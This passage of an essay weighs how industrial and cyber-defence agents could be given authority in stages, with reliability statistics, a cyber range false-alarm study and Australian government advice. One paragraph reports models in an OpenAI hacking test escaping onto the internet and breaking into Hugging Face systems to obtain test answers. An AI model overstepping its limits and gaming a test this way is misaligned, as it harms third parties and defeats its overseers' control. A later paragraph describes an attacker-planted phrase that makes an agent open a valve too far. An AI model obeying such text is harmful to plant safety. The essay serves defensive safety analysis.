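In Le and Stadler's model, the penalty is 2 points for resetting a computer and 3 for resetting a tank process, so resetting everything loses 12 points. A tank process under the attacker's control loses 10 points every 30 seconds. If a reset would prevent one such period, it is worthwhile when the chance of corruption exceeds 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. If the attacker would otherwise keep control for five minutes, the reset would prevent a loss of 100 points, and the threshold falls to 3%. An agent acting at that threshold would break even although 97 of every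 100 processes it reset were healthy.

That might be sensible if the 3-point penalty reflected the actual harm of a reboot, but the penalty is the same whatever the tank is doing. Suppose the storage tank's controller takes three minutes to reboot and the inlet valve stays where it was. At a net inflow of 5 cubic metres a minute, the liquid rises 30 centimetres, which is harmless if the level starts at 6 metres but sets off the trip if it starts at 8.8. Resetting everything would also shut off the operators' screens while nothing was controlling the level. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, and plan to add safety constraints in tests on an industrial testbed.

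The agent may not need the dangerous options, though. In the model, the attacker can tamper with a tank only through one of the three supervisory computers. An agent that could reset those computers, one at a time, might stop most attacks before they reached the tanks. The plant could then delay any reset of a tank process until the operator agreed or separate software confirmed that the tank's level was low.

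### False alarms

The replica's ordinary traffic came from simple scripts, so tests on it give little evidence of how often such an agent would misread a busy real network. A larger experiment measured the damage that false alarms can cause. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) used an automated hacking tool to attack an office-style network of 37 virtual machines in 134 two-hour sessions. The defender could shut down a machine or cut it off from the rest of the network. Five people with experience reading security logs did the same job.

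The table shows the average costs while simulated staff used the network. The direct attacker headed for one machine, and the roaming attacker explored more widely.

| Defender | Roaming attacker: harm from attack | Roaming attacker: disruption by defender | Direct attacker: harm from attack | Direct attacker: disruption by defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
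| Trained agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| Agent trained with some false alarms | 3,032 | 5,565 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,141 | 815 |

The trained agent reduced the harm from the direct attacker to about two-thirds of what it was with people in charge, but caused 14 times as much disruption. Doing nothing would have done less damage overall than using any of the automated defenders. The agents' main mistake was shutting down healthy machines after harmless activity by the simulated staff. Training with false alarms helped a lot, which suggests that better agents are possible.

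Only two people faced the roaming attacker and three faced the direct one, and they had nothing else to do for those two hours. The costs also reflect the priorities of one organisation, which valued keeping machines running. Even so, Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their agents are far from practical use, mainly because of false alarms, where acting quickly doesn't help.

### Australia's advice on agents in cyber defence

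The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on agents on 24 July, after an OpenAI test went wrong. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype could hack, with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off. To get the answers to the test, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models.

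The agency still expects agents to become a powerful help to defenders. It advises organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to increase autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". People should approve high-impact actions, and organisations should be able to stop an agent and, if necessary, reverse its actions.

A companion guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, says AI could run many response playbooks in parallel "at machine speed" during several simultaneous incidents, which would solve part of the staffing problem. But the agency would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and it wants a person to approve any "high impact or state-changing" action. Read strictly, these rules conflict, because every reset changes the state of something. The sensible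 reading is that approval in advance is enough for small, reversible changes.

On that reading, resetting the engineering workstation would qualify for automatic action, but resetting a tank process would not, because the minutes without control cannot be recovered. Resetting everything clearly would not qualify either. The guide also warns against poorly governed connections that let AI start actions directly in operational environments, and advises organisations to test how their defences work when the AI fails.

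### How much evidence is enough?

The Australian agency's July advice is to increase autonomy only as confidence grows, but it gives no number. The rule for failure-free tests can supply one. If n independent, representative trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. Showing that it is at most 0.01 therefore takes about 300 failure-free trials, and showing that it is at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000.

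The tank gets three deliveries a day, and its old controller failed once in ten years, or about once in 11,000 deliveries. To be as reliable as the controller it replaces, the agent must have a failure probability of roughly 0.0001 per delivery.

| Failure probability per delivery | Trials without a failure | One tank | 50 tanks | Simulation, one delivery a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 100 days | 2 days | 5 hours |
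| 0.001 | 3,000 | 2.7 years | 20 days | 2 days |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 27 years | 200 days | 3 weeks |
| 0.000001 | 3,000,000 | 2,700 years | 55 years | 5.7 years |

One failure lengthens the test considerably. The bound becomes about 4.7/n, so showing 0.01 would take some 470 trials instead of 300.

How reliable the agent must be depends on what else protects the plant. If the agent can move only the inlet valve, and the alarm, trip and wall all still work, it only needs to be as reliable as the old controller. If it can also defeat the alarm and the trip, it can fail no more than once in 10,000 years, based on the earlier worst-case calculation. Showing that would take 30,000 years of operation without a failure, or 600 years with 50 tanks running at once. Removing the agent's access to the alarm and the trip reduces the evidence needed by a factor of 1,000, far more than better testing could.

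At NASA, Butler and Finelli worked through a more extreme case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years to see a failure.

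Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month in real life, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same test takes only 16 days. Decisions about bypassing a trip are also rare, so a simulator could produce thousands of them quickly. But somebody has to judge whether each decision was right, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes longer than running the software.

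Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, researchers on software reliability, reached similar conclusions from another direction. Suppose that an observer who knows nothing about a system sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that the observer should then put the chance of a further t hours without failure at

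t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will survive another 1,000 is only 50%. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective, reports that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts had therefore moved to whether the simulated environment was realistic and whether the program that checked each test result could be trusted.

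The same test can be much stronger evidence if engineers understand the system's design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. Engineers can become that confident in an agent's guard, such as a float switch or a short program, by examining how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for AI, so engineers can't use the same reasoning for the agent itself.

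### Updates and attackers

A record of success applies only to one version of an agent under one set of conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix to a program can make it worse by an unlimited amount, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Replacing an agent's underlying model is a much bigger change than most fixes. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, a single tank receives about 365 deliveries per version, which is too few to show a failure probability below about 0.8%, however many years the agent works there.

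Discarding the whole record after every change may be too strict. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give a method for keeping some of it. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand good winter trials then count for about 120 summer ones. The car stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. It would be hard to justify 90% confidence, before any testing, that a new language model is at least as safe as the old one.

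An attacker can also undermine the count, because the 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose that an odd phrase, found in one delivery note out of 100,000, makes the agent open the valve too far. The chance of meeting that phrase in 30,000 ordinary deliveries is only about 26%, so the agent would probably pass. An attacker who discovered the phrase could then put it in every note and make the agent fail every time. More ordinary trials would not help, so the plant needs people who try to make the agent fail, and limits that hold when they succeed.

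The trials must also be independent. Three hundred deliveries of the same liquid from the same supplier may amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that doubts about independence lower the confidence an assessor can draw from a perfect record, even for a simple reactor protection system.

Finally, the safety argument itself may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses of this kind are often mistaken. Suppose an analysis puts an agent's failure probability at 0.0001, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 0.01. The average is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0011, which is 11 times the claimed value. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong,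 so a plant may gain more from a second, independent safeguard than from another 10,000 trials.

### Widening authority in stages

No plant can collect evidence from 30,000 deliveries before the first one, so several groups propose giving agents authority gradually. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) sets out the statistical version, in which the owner starts at a scale small enough to keep the risk acceptable, then uses the record of safe operation to justify a larger one.

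Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows roughly how slowly this goes when nobody can vouch for the design. To have a 90% chance of completing the next stage without a failure, the plant should make it no longer than a ninth of the record so far, which means 33 more deliveries after 300 good ones. The formula also shows why Bloomfield and Rushby insist on justified confidence before the first stage. They accept the safety researcher Koopman's criticism that early users face a greater risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the early risk is itself tolerable, a judgement in which people living near the first tank might want a say.

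Most proposals begin with a stage in which the agent can do no harm. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a new agent only observes. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse satellite images during disasters, includes a "shadow" stage in which the agent works on live events but nobody releases its results. The owner measures how often the agent agrees with human analysts, how often it sensibly declines to answer and how much time it saves. The agent must do well on these measures across different kinds of disaster.

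At the tank, the agent could receive live readings and propose commands for 100 days while the old controller did the work. This would cover 300 deliveries at no risk, but it has three blind spots:

- The agent's choices have no effect, so nobody learns what would have happened when it disagreed with the controller. A simulation can only estimate this.
- Rare events will probably not occur. The old controller fails once in ten years, so the chance of seeing a failure in 100 days is less than 3%. The plant would have to replay past incidents or invent new ones.
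- Agreement with people is a poor measure when the people are wrong. A shadow agent at Three Mile Island would have scored well by recommending that the operators turn off the emergency cooling.

After the shadow stage, the plant could let the agent run one tank with the net inflow capped at 2.5 cubic metres a minute, which gives the operator 20 minutes between the alarm and the trip. It could later raise the cap to 5. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* recommends this kind of step for an agent that has succeeded in a test environment. The agent should at first be allowed only small, closely watched and preferably reversible effects in the real environment, rather than the full authority that the owner might eventually allow.

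The proposals differ on who decides a promotion and what can reverse it. *The Digital Apprentice* treats each skill separately. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) covers agents that repair large computer networks, *Soei* (2026) covers coding agents, and *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) covers agents that repeat routine tasks.

| Proposal | How an agent gains authority | How it loses authority |
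|---|---|---|
| *The Digital Apprentice* | Evidence of competence at that skill, plus a person's recorded authorisation | Automatically, when quality falls |
| *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* | Performance above set thresholds for a minimum period | A jump in failures can return the whole system to giving advice, and repeated human overrides trigger a review |
| *Soei* | Good enough results on a fixed set of tests for that type of task | Automatically, when a measure passes its threshold, for example after a model upgrade |
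| *Making Agents More Consistent* | A person authorises each specific increase | A safeguard intervenes, the agent's choices keep diverging from the reference, its behaviour drifts, or a person revokes it |

Requiring a person to authorise each promotion seems worthwhile at a plant. Promotions are rare, so the reviewer has days to read the evidence and is much less prone to approval fatigue than one who handles 200 requests a shift. Promoting the agent separately for each skill also suits the tank, since a perfect record of adjusting the inlet valve is no evidence that the agent can be trusted to silence alarms.

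A low rate of human overrides could mean that the agent is reliable or that the operators have stopped checking. The highest level in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* lets an agent refine its own procedures, and each refinement, like other updates, would weaken the record that justified its promotion. There is also little evidence that staging works in practice. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* leaves experiments on its staged expansion to future work, and *Trust Before Autonomy* reports that nobody has published a shadow study of an agent in its field.

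### Taking authority away

The proposals largely agree that an agent should lose authority more easily than it gains it. *Making Agents More Consistent* requires no permission to reduce an agent's autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* doesn't allow an owner to promote an agent based on results that are outdated or contradicted by newer ones, and a waiting period can stop an agent from switching repeatedly between levels.

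The plant could write down the conditions for the tank before the agent starts work. The agent would go back to giving advice if the trip operated during one of its deliveries, if the filter cut its requests unusually often, if its predictions of the level stopped matching the readings, or if it tried to use equipment outside its permissions. A new model version would send it back to the shadow stage. A change of liquid or a new pump would too, because the old trials would no longer represent the job.

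Withdrawing authority from agents can create a danger. If a fault in the shared model demoted the agents at all 50 tanks at once, one operator could have to run every tank by hand. The conventional controllers should take over instead. They must be safe without the agent, because an attacker might also trigger a demotion on purpose.

Bypassing the trip hardly fits any of these schemes. If technicians ask for a bypass once a month, it would take 25 years to collect 300 real decisions, and a supplier that replaced its model every four months would have replaced it 75 times by then.
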